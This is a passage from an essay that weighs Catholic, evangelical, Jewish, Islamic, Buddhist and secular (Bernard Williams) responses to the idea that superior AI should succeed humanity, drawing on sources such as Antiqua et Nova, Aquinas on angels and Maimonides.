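Machines already surpass people at many things. The Vatican's earlier *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) concedes that AI can produce text and images with a speed and skill that often rival or exceed ours. Leo's claim that humanity may not be "surpassed" must therefore mean that nothing may make it obsolete. He thinks people reach the true "more than human" through grace, God's free gift, which raises them to share in God's life. Like the Cyborgs, he hopes for something beyond ordinary human life, but he thinks nobody can build it.

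*Antiqua et Nova* also grounds each person's dignity in the image of God, and holds that it remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person who is suffering. That is enough to reject the first premise. The Vatican also disputes the second, arguing that AI performs tasks but does not think, has no body and cannot feel empathy. A footnote adds that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". If this means that no behaviour could ever count as evidence of thought, successionists will reasonably ask how the Vatican knows. The Vatican would do better to rest its case on dignity, because if Ben's worth doesn't depend on what he can do, advances in AI don't threaten it.

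### Building gods

De Garis makes his view easy for religious critics to attack. He calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion" that would satisfy the religious impulses of people who reject traditional faiths, and says Cosmists will feel they are building gods when they build artilects.

The Vatican says that substituting something humans have made for God is idolatry. The Psalms mock idols that have mouths but do not speak, and the Vatican thinks AI may be more seductive than those idols because it can speak, or at least seem to. People who worship AI, it adds, are really worshipping humanity and become slaves of their own work. It also quotes the Book of Wisdom, where the man who makes an idol is better than the idol because he has been alive and it never has.

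That last point would fail against a conscious AI, but the charge of idolatry would still apply. The early Christians refused to worship living Roman emperors, though they obeyed them in most other things, including paying taxes. So a ban on worshipping AI doesn't by itself forbid AI rule, and it hardly applies to a successionist like Faggella, who asks people to hand over the future but not to pray to whoever receives it. The ban matters most where people would trust an artilect's judgement without question because they thought of it as a god.

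### What the image of God might be

Genesis doesn't explain what the image of God is. Noreen Herzfeld, a scholar of theology and computing, compared readings of it as a capacity humans have, a task God gives them, and a relationship in *In Our Image* (2002). *Antiqua et Nova* contains material for all three readings, which have very different consequences for a very capable AI.

The capacity said to make humans the image of God is usually reason. The Vatican quotes Augustine, who located the image in the faculty that makes humans superior to irrational animals. This is close to the successionists' first premise. If reason puts us above the animals, a machine that reasoned better might bear the image more fully than we do. The Vatican answers that reason belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly", so a baby has it as much as a philosopher. This protects the baby's status, but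 it doesn't explain why a machine could not have a rational nature of its own. To rule that out, the Vatican must rely on its claim that AI does not really think.

If the image of God is a task, humans are to cultivate and care for the earth on God's behalf. They hold this post by appointment, like the steward of an estate, so an AI's superior ability gives it no claim to replace them, though it might give them a reason to delegate. The Vatican allows people to use AI in decisions but wants ultimate responsibility to stay with humans, which rules out the kind of handover Faggella has in mind.

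Herzfeld prefers the third reading, which she takes from the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, in which the image lies in the relationships human beings have with God and with one another. Intelligence then matters only as far as those relationships need it. The theologian Marius Dorobantu goes further and suggests that human cognitive weaknesses may help people form relationships by making them vulnerable and dependent on one another. A far more powerful mind without those weaknesses could be worse at forming relationships. Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian, holds that God confers dignity on people and draws them towards a future in which they will bear the image fully. If he is right, people have dignity before they achieve anything, so a machine could not surpass it by being cleverer.

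The relational reading protects humans best, but it can't guarantee that only they will bear God's image. A God who freely enters a relationship with humans could presumably do the same with an AI. The AI would then share human dignity, but this would not mean that it inherits humans' place.

### Preferring humans without God

Some believers argue that unless humans are made in the image of God, nobody has any ground for preferring them, and that a consistent atheist must accept the charge of speciesism that Page made against Musk. Successionists agree, but the English philosopher Bernard Williams, an atheist, thought both groups were wrong.

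Williams's lecture "The Human Prejudice" defended the view that it matters morally whether a creature is human. In a description printed by the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that critics of this view were trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe". They assume that people who favour humans must believe humans are more important from some cosmic point of view. Williams thought there was no such point of view, and that we need no reason to favour humans beyond the fact that they matter more to us.

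*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) sets out how Williams turned the argument on his critics, who propose to value rationality or self-awareness instead of humanity. Williams asks why those qualities should matter. If they matter because we care about them, we care about human beings too. If they are simply better, whatever anyone cares about, the critics have brought back the cosmic point of view. The same question can be put to de Garis. A bit rate a trillion trillion times ours may impress people who value bit rates, but there is no cosmic point of view from which it makes a mind more important.

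Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed us. He thought people could resist out of loyalty to their own kind, as a cultural group might resist a stronger group that wanted to absorb it. The same thought experiment works with an AI in place of the aliens. *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay posted online, imagines a similar case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The writer would still refuse to choose a "better" AI over human descendants, but would support building a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

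The obvious objection is that racists also appeal to loyalty to their own kind. Williams knew how much violence such appeals had excused. He pointed out that racists usually offer reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, which turn out to be rationalisations, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. The philosopher Julian Savulescu replied that this difference is accidental, since a racist could also stop offering reasons. I think he is right that it doesn't settle the matter. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, raises the remaining question of which loyalties are acceptable. Loyalty to one's family is acceptable partly because it has limits. Parents may rescue their own child first, but they may not kill someone else's child to give theirs a better life. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing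 to hand over the future, but it would not justify torturing a conscious machine.

Savulescu also argued that species is arbitrary. He reasoned that we would hardly mind discovering that half the people we know were made of silicon, so being human can't matter. Grau answers that we would go on thinking of them as human, because the everyday idea of a human being has little to do with chemistry or genes. This refutes the charge, in Tegmark's version of Page's insult, that people prefer carbon to silicon. It also means that loyalty to humanity might one day extend to some machines, if they lived among us closely enough for long enough.

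Williams allows people who care about humanity to go on caring, but he offers much less against someone who, after careful thought, cares more about Faggella's flame. Savulescu complained that on this kind of view, parents who did not love their children would have no reason to care for them. Grau replies, correctly, that Williams thought people could discover new reasons through deliberation and imagination, but some successionists have deliberated for decades. Against them, Leo can claim that humans have worth whether or not anyone values them. Williams would have called this claim a relic of an enchanted world, and Leo would agree that in his world somebody beyond humanity cares what happens to humanity.

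The successionist will answer that an appeal to God-given dignity persuades only people who believe in God. This is largely correct as a point about persuasion, and a government could hardly ban artilects on the authority of Genesis alone in a country where many citizens reject it. But unbelievers can accept equal dignity on other grounds. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights affirms it without mentioning God, and the Vatican calls human rights "an important point of convergence in the search for common ground". The successionist's first premise, that worth rises with intelligence, is no easier to prove to a doubter. No measurement shows it, and the example of Ben is a reason not to believe it.

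## How much human primacy religious traditions require

Not every religious tradition claims that humans have a special worth, have a special role and must not be replaced; some make only part of this claim. Most of the traditions' texts show what believers are committed to, but they are much older than AI and so were not written in reply to Moravec or Faggella.

### Catholic teaching and the angels

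The Catholic Church makes all three claims. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a document by the International Theological Commission that the Vatican published in 2026 with Pope Leo's approval, discusses them in detail. The commission's theologians advise the Vatican's doctrinal office, and their documents carry less authority than an encyclical. The commission holds that human dignity is an unearned gift from God, and that humans are "responsible stewards of the physical universe" who must account to God for how they look after it. It knows that some people dream of replacing humanity, and it rejects "any form of substitution or suppression of the human".

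The commission calls its position "situated anthropocentrism", a phrase from Pope Francis. It holds that humans have a unique and central value, but that their lives make no sense, and could not continue, without other creatures. It therefore warns against treating animals as objects to exploit, and against treating pets almost as persons, as some rich societies do. In its section on the unique position of humans in the cosmos, it places them above "the whole sum of mere things". This ranks a machine without a mind below humans, but leaves open where a conscious one would rank.

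Christians already believe that angels have greater minds than humans, and on one reading of Psalm 8, God still gave the earth to humans. The psalm, which the commission quotes, says that God made human beings "a little lower than the angels" and put everything under their feet. The Hebrew word translated as "angels" can also mean God, and many modern Bibles translate it that way. But the New Testament's Letter to the Hebrews follows the version with angels, and adds that God has not put the world to come under the angels' rule.

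Thomas Aquinas concluded in the thirteenth century that angels are, absolutely speaking, more in God's image than humans are. He argued in *Whether the angels are more to the image of God than man*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, that the image consists chiefly in having an intellect, and that angels have better intellects. He thought humans are more like God in a few other respects. A human comes from a human, as God the Son comes from God the Father, and the soul is present in every part of the body, as God is in every part of the world. But Aquinas thought these likenesses count only in a creature that already has an intellect, since otherwise animals would be in God's image too.

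Aquinas accepted something close to the successionist's first premise, that a greater mind ranks higher, but he never inferred that angels should replace us. If Catholics have believed in angels with superior intellects for two thousand years without feeling obsolete, a superior artificial intellect doesn't by itself threaten their doctrine.

The comparison with angels is less reassuring about control. Angels don't compete with us for land or electricity because they need neither. Aquinas also believed that God governs lower creatures through higher ones and gives each person a guardian angel, so he can't have thought it degrading to take guidance from a better mind. But he believed guardian angels get their authority from God, while an AI would have been given its authority by a company or government, or would have taken it.

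### What evangelicals say people may not hand over

American evangelicals put more weight on humanity's special role. In April 2019 the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, released a twelve-article statement of principles on AI with about 65 initial signatories. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), the signatories say that people should never use technology to "usurp or subvert" the dominion God has entrusted "solely to humanity", and that no AI will ever equal God's image-bearers in worth.

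The statement allows AI to inform human moral decisions but denies that humans "can or should cede" their accountability to it. If they can't cede it, they remain accountable even after giving up control. A general who puts a machine in command of his army, for example, is still to blame for what it does, even if he can no longer stop it. Giving up control would therefore be reckless, because people would answer to God for acts they could no longer correct. This objection applies much more to an irrevocable handover than to one people could reverse.

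The last article declares that nothing humans create will be able to "supplant humanity as His image-bearers". This rules out only the loss of a status, and doesn't predict that succession will never happen. Machines could run every government on earth and humans would still bear God's image, as the Israelites did when they were slaves in Egypt. The signatories say they do not fear the future, but Russell Moore, who then led the body that issued the statement, said that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI. Years earlier he had asked his students to think through whether a church might baptise robots or cyborgs.

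The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution from June 2023, concedes that AI will surpass human ability in particular ways. This doesn't conflict with its view of human value, which it says is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". It also calls humans "the pinnacle of the created order". Unless that means only the visible order, it goes further than Psalm 8, which places humans below the angels, whom God also created.

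Some Jewish leaders have joined evangelicals in defending human control of AI. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* describes a declaration signed in Rome in October 2025 by a group that included the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and the Israeli thinker Micah Goodman. But people can support human control for safety reasons without believing in human primacy.

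### Maimonides on what the universe is for

Moses Maimonides, the most influential Jewish philosopher of the Middle Ages, argued that humans were not the purpose of the universe in *The Universe has No other Purpose…*, a chapter of his *Guide for the Perplexed*. His opponents said that God made everything for humans, so that they might serve him. Maimonides asked them whether God could have made humans without the heavens. If he could, then on their view the heavens serve no purpose. Maimonides also asked what the service is for, since God gains nothing from it. If it makes people perfect, one can ask what their perfection is for. The questions end only with the answer that God willed it, and Maimonides thought people might as well give that answer at the start. In his view, God willed the stars, the angels and human beings, and each exists for its own sake.

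He then had to explain the verse in Genesis that gives humans dominion over the animals. He read it as a description of the nature God gave humans, not of the purpose for which God made them. He compared people who think the stars exist to give them light to a citizen who thinks the country chose its king to keep burglars out of his house, when that is only one of the things the king does.

In the *Guide*, Maimonides ranked humans above everything else made of earthly matter but called them "exceedingly inferior" to the heavenly spheres and the Intelligences, the bodiless minds he identified with angels. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The Purpose of Creation in the Thought of the Rambam* quotes his earlier introduction to the Mishnah, the oldest code of rabbinic law, where he wrote that everything below the moon exists only for man. The two texts conflict less than they seem to, because in the *Guide*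 he also grants that in one sense all earthly things exist for humans, the most perfect of them. He mainly rejects the idea that the stars and angels exist for humans too.

His view of the universe therefore easily allows for minds better than ours. But it gives successionists little support, because they also explain humanity by a purpose it serves. Sutton's history of the universe presents people as the stage that leads to designed minds. If each kind of being exists for its own sake, humans don't exist to produce AI, just as the stars don't exist to serve humans.

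Jewish law protects human life without relying on humanity's place in the universe. Genesis 9 forbids murder because God made humans in his image. The law also bears on voluntary extinction, in which people stop having children and leave the world to machines. The Mishnah makes having children a duty, at least for men, and cites Isaiah's statement that God formed the earth "to be inhabited". Maimonides listed that verse among those that seem to support the view he rejected, that the universe exists for humanity's sake. A Jew can agree with him and still think that humanity has no right to die out by choice.

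### Islam and the right to replace

In the Qur'an, God honours humans and also warns them that he can do without them. In 2:30 God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on the earth. Many modern Muslims take the word to mean God's steward or deputy. The angels object that humans will spread corruption and shed blood, and God answers that he knows what they do not. In 17:70 he says that he has honoured the children of Adam and preferred them above "many" of those he created. The twelfth-century commentator al-Zamakhshari read "many" as excluding the angels. Other Muslims have ranked at least the prophets above the angels.

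*Khalifa* can also mean a successor. The early commentator al-Tabari recorded a tradition in which the jinn, beings made of fire, lived on earth first and ruined it with bloodshed, until God sent angels to drive them out and settled Adam there. On this account, humans took over from an earlier kind of mind. Sarra Tlili, in *Animals in the Qur'an* (2012), disputes the reading of *khalifa* as God's deputy and argues that the Qur'an puts God, not humanity, at the centre of the world. Her subject is animals, but if she is right, a Muslim has less reason to claim a permanent human right to rule.

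The Qur'an also contains an argument from greater worth, made by Iblis, the devil. When God orders the angels to bow to Adam, Iblis refuses, saying he is better because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. God expels him. The story is not about machines, but if someone applies it to them, it counts equally against a person who thinks a mind deserves to rule because it runs on better material and a person who despises a mind for being made of silicon.

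According to Quran 35:16, God can remove humanity and bring a new creation if he wishes. The Bible has similar passages. In Genesis, God floods the earth and starts again with one family. In Exodus, he offers to destroy the Israelites and make a new nation from Moses, but Moses dissuades him. In their resolution, Southern Baptists expect God to end the world in his own time. So Jews, Christians and Muslims can't say that humanity has an unconditional right to stay on earth.

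These traditions accept that God may end humanity's place in the world, but they deny that people may make that decision for God, even if they have found a successor that would take better care of it. The International Theological Commission writes that only God can decide who is born and who dies.

A believer who favoured succession might reply that God often acts through people, and that AI engineers could be carrying out his plan to replace us. But in Isaiah, God uses the Assyrian army to punish Israel, then punishes Assyria, whose king had meant only to conquer and destroy. Being part of God's plan doesn't excuse what people do. To justify replacing us, an engineer would need something closer to a command from God, and most Jews, Christians and Muslims would be deeply suspicious of anyone who claimed to have received one.

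### Buddhism and the value of a human birth

Buddhists have no creator who could appoint or replace humans, but they prize human life. In an early discourse, the Buddha describes a blind turtle that surfaces from the ocean once in a hundred years. He says being born human is about as likely as the turtle putting its neck through a yoke drifting on the waves. Human birth is precious because humans are well placed to reach awakening, not because they rank highest. Gods live longer and more pleasantly, but their comfort makes it hard for them to see why they should seek release from the cycle of rebirth. Animals suffer too much and understand too little to seek it.

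A machine could in principle be well placed for awakening too. In conversations with scientists published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama said he could not rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer if the physical conditions and karma were right. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori went further in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), arguing that robots have buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. Neither man was discussing whether machines should take over.

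Buddhists make the first of the three claims in a limited form. Human life has a special value, but other beings might come to share it, and Buddhist ethics gives humans no exclusive role to defend. Buddhists would still condemn a violent succession, because the first precept forbids killing any living being. Whether they objected to a peaceful one would depend on how it affected the chances of awakening. A rich, long-lived machine civilisation that had abolished its own discomfort might resemble the heavens of the gods, which Buddhists consider less favourable to awakening than human life.

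### Believers who make room for successors

Some Christians think their own tradition claims too much for humanity. Kawuki Mukasa, a retired Anglican priest in Ontario, argues this in a five-part series for the newspaper The Anglican on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields as people do. In *Why our theologies keep ending with us*, he criticises the assumption that the universe's story ends when humanity's does. He calls humans "at most, a transitional species" and imagines successors who surpass them in art, morality and perhaps spirituality. The final part, *We can deepen our sense of the divine if we try*, suggests that artificial or hybrid descendants may inherit human faith.

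Like Moravec and Sutton, Mukasa compares AI to human descendants, but he draws on African traditions in which ancestors continue to guide the living. He writes in The Anglican that a worthy ancestor blesses descendants instead of dominating them, so people should prepare AGI "to live well in a world we may not be part of". Mukasa sets conditions for people, rather than for the machine as Faggella does with his "worthy successor", and he says much less about what people may do if the descendants turn out badly.

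In another part of the series in The Anglican, however, he insists that his theology "is not about the erasure of humanity". In it, humans lose their exclusive rank, and perhaps their control of the future, but remain stewards and companions in a larger community of minds.

Part of his case, the claim in The Anglican that AGI is a Copernican moment, is weaker than it looks. He argues that the privileged link between God and humanity will break once non-human minds can reason and make moral decisions. But Aquinas and Maimonides both believed that angels had been doing this since before Adam, and doing it better than humans. AGI would therefore be less of a shock to Christians who remembered the angels than to those who had forgotten them.

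Scott McLaren, an Anglican layman who teaches at York University in Toronto, replied to Mukasa in The Anglican's *Before we rewrite theology for AI*. He agrees that people are responsible for what they build, but thinks that calling AI our offspring assumes it is alive, which nobody has shown. He says flatly that current systems have no inner life, but he also says that nobody can explain how consciousness arises even in human brains, which ought to make him less sure. His main argument doesn't depend on AI lacking an inner life. He writes that Jesus does not treat humanity as "scaffolding", and that human dignity rests on God's having bound himself to humanity, a bond that would survive the arrival of conscious machines.

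That is a good reply to anyone who thinks humans are disposable, but like the relational reading of the image of God, it leaves room for machines to share the bond. In *Bemba Mystico-Relationality and the Possibility of Artificial General Intelligence*, Kaunda draws on the relational thought of the Bemba people of southern Africa to argue that AI might come to share in the image of God.

Christian transhumanists want to change humanity rather than replace it. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to Leo's encyclical, accepts his warning about the danger to the weakest. It argues that his Renaissance humanism may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age. It also argues that Christians may use technology in becoming "more than human", as long as they do this through faith, hope and love and without "escaping humanity". It doesn't discuss AI successors. One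 reader asked why it didn't say "more fully human", since "more than human" suggests that God's creation of humans was not enough.

In *Orthodoxy, Magnifica Humanitas, and transhumanism*, Woloschak recognises Leo's own "more than human", which comes by grace, as what Orthodox Christians call theosis. On that view, transhumanists have the right ambition but pursue it partly by the wrong means. A better memory or a longer life might be welcome, but neither brings anyone closer to God.

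The Catholic theologian Ilia Delio asks for a larger change. In the Center for Christogenesis' *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, she objects to Leo's call in the encyclical to "remain" human. She prefers "become", which she takes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard thought that evolution moves towards greater complexity and consciousness. He believed that human minds were converging, with the help of technology, into a shared sphere of thought that he called the noosphere, and that the process would end in the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. Leo treats the next threshold in evolution as another Tower of Babel, and Delio replies that to fear it is "to fear where Christ is already drawing us".

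She too stops short of endorsing succession. She writes that Teilhard's Omega is not "techno sapiens replacing biological humanity" and that the noosphere intensifies biological life without replacing it. Like Teilhard, she warns that minds could converge without love, which would produce totalitarianism.

The commission had already rejected the idea that humanity needs "an evolutionary leap beyond the present condition". It says people need to be saved, and that salvation surpasses humanity only by taking it up, purifying it and recreating it. Delio and the Vatican are therefore closer than her essay suggests, since both expect God to transform human beings and neither wants anything to supersede them. In a message of March 2025, Pope Francis praised Teilhard's attempt to bring faith and science together as daring and inspiring, though partial and unfinished. Delio and the Vatican disagree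 over whether evolution and technology are part of how God transforms people. Delio's evidence is that humans are what an earlier form of life became when it surpassed itself. This is true, but most earlier forms of life died out without surpassing themselves.

Teilhard can sound like a successionist, since he described humanity as evolution become conscious of itself. *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us* (Dorobantu, 2021) compares Teilhard's tradition with what it calls the midwife proposal, the idea that humanity's cosmic task is to deliver a greater intelligence and then make way for it. One example is the British scientist James Lovelock, who predicted electronic beings that think 10,000 times faster than people. He expected them to keep humans much as people keep pets, because living things help to cool the planet. Dorobantu wonders why they wouldn't keep other living things and drop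 humans, the species that has done most to heat the planet. He judges the midwife proposal's likeness to Christian thought superficial, because Teilhard expected humanity to still be there at the end.
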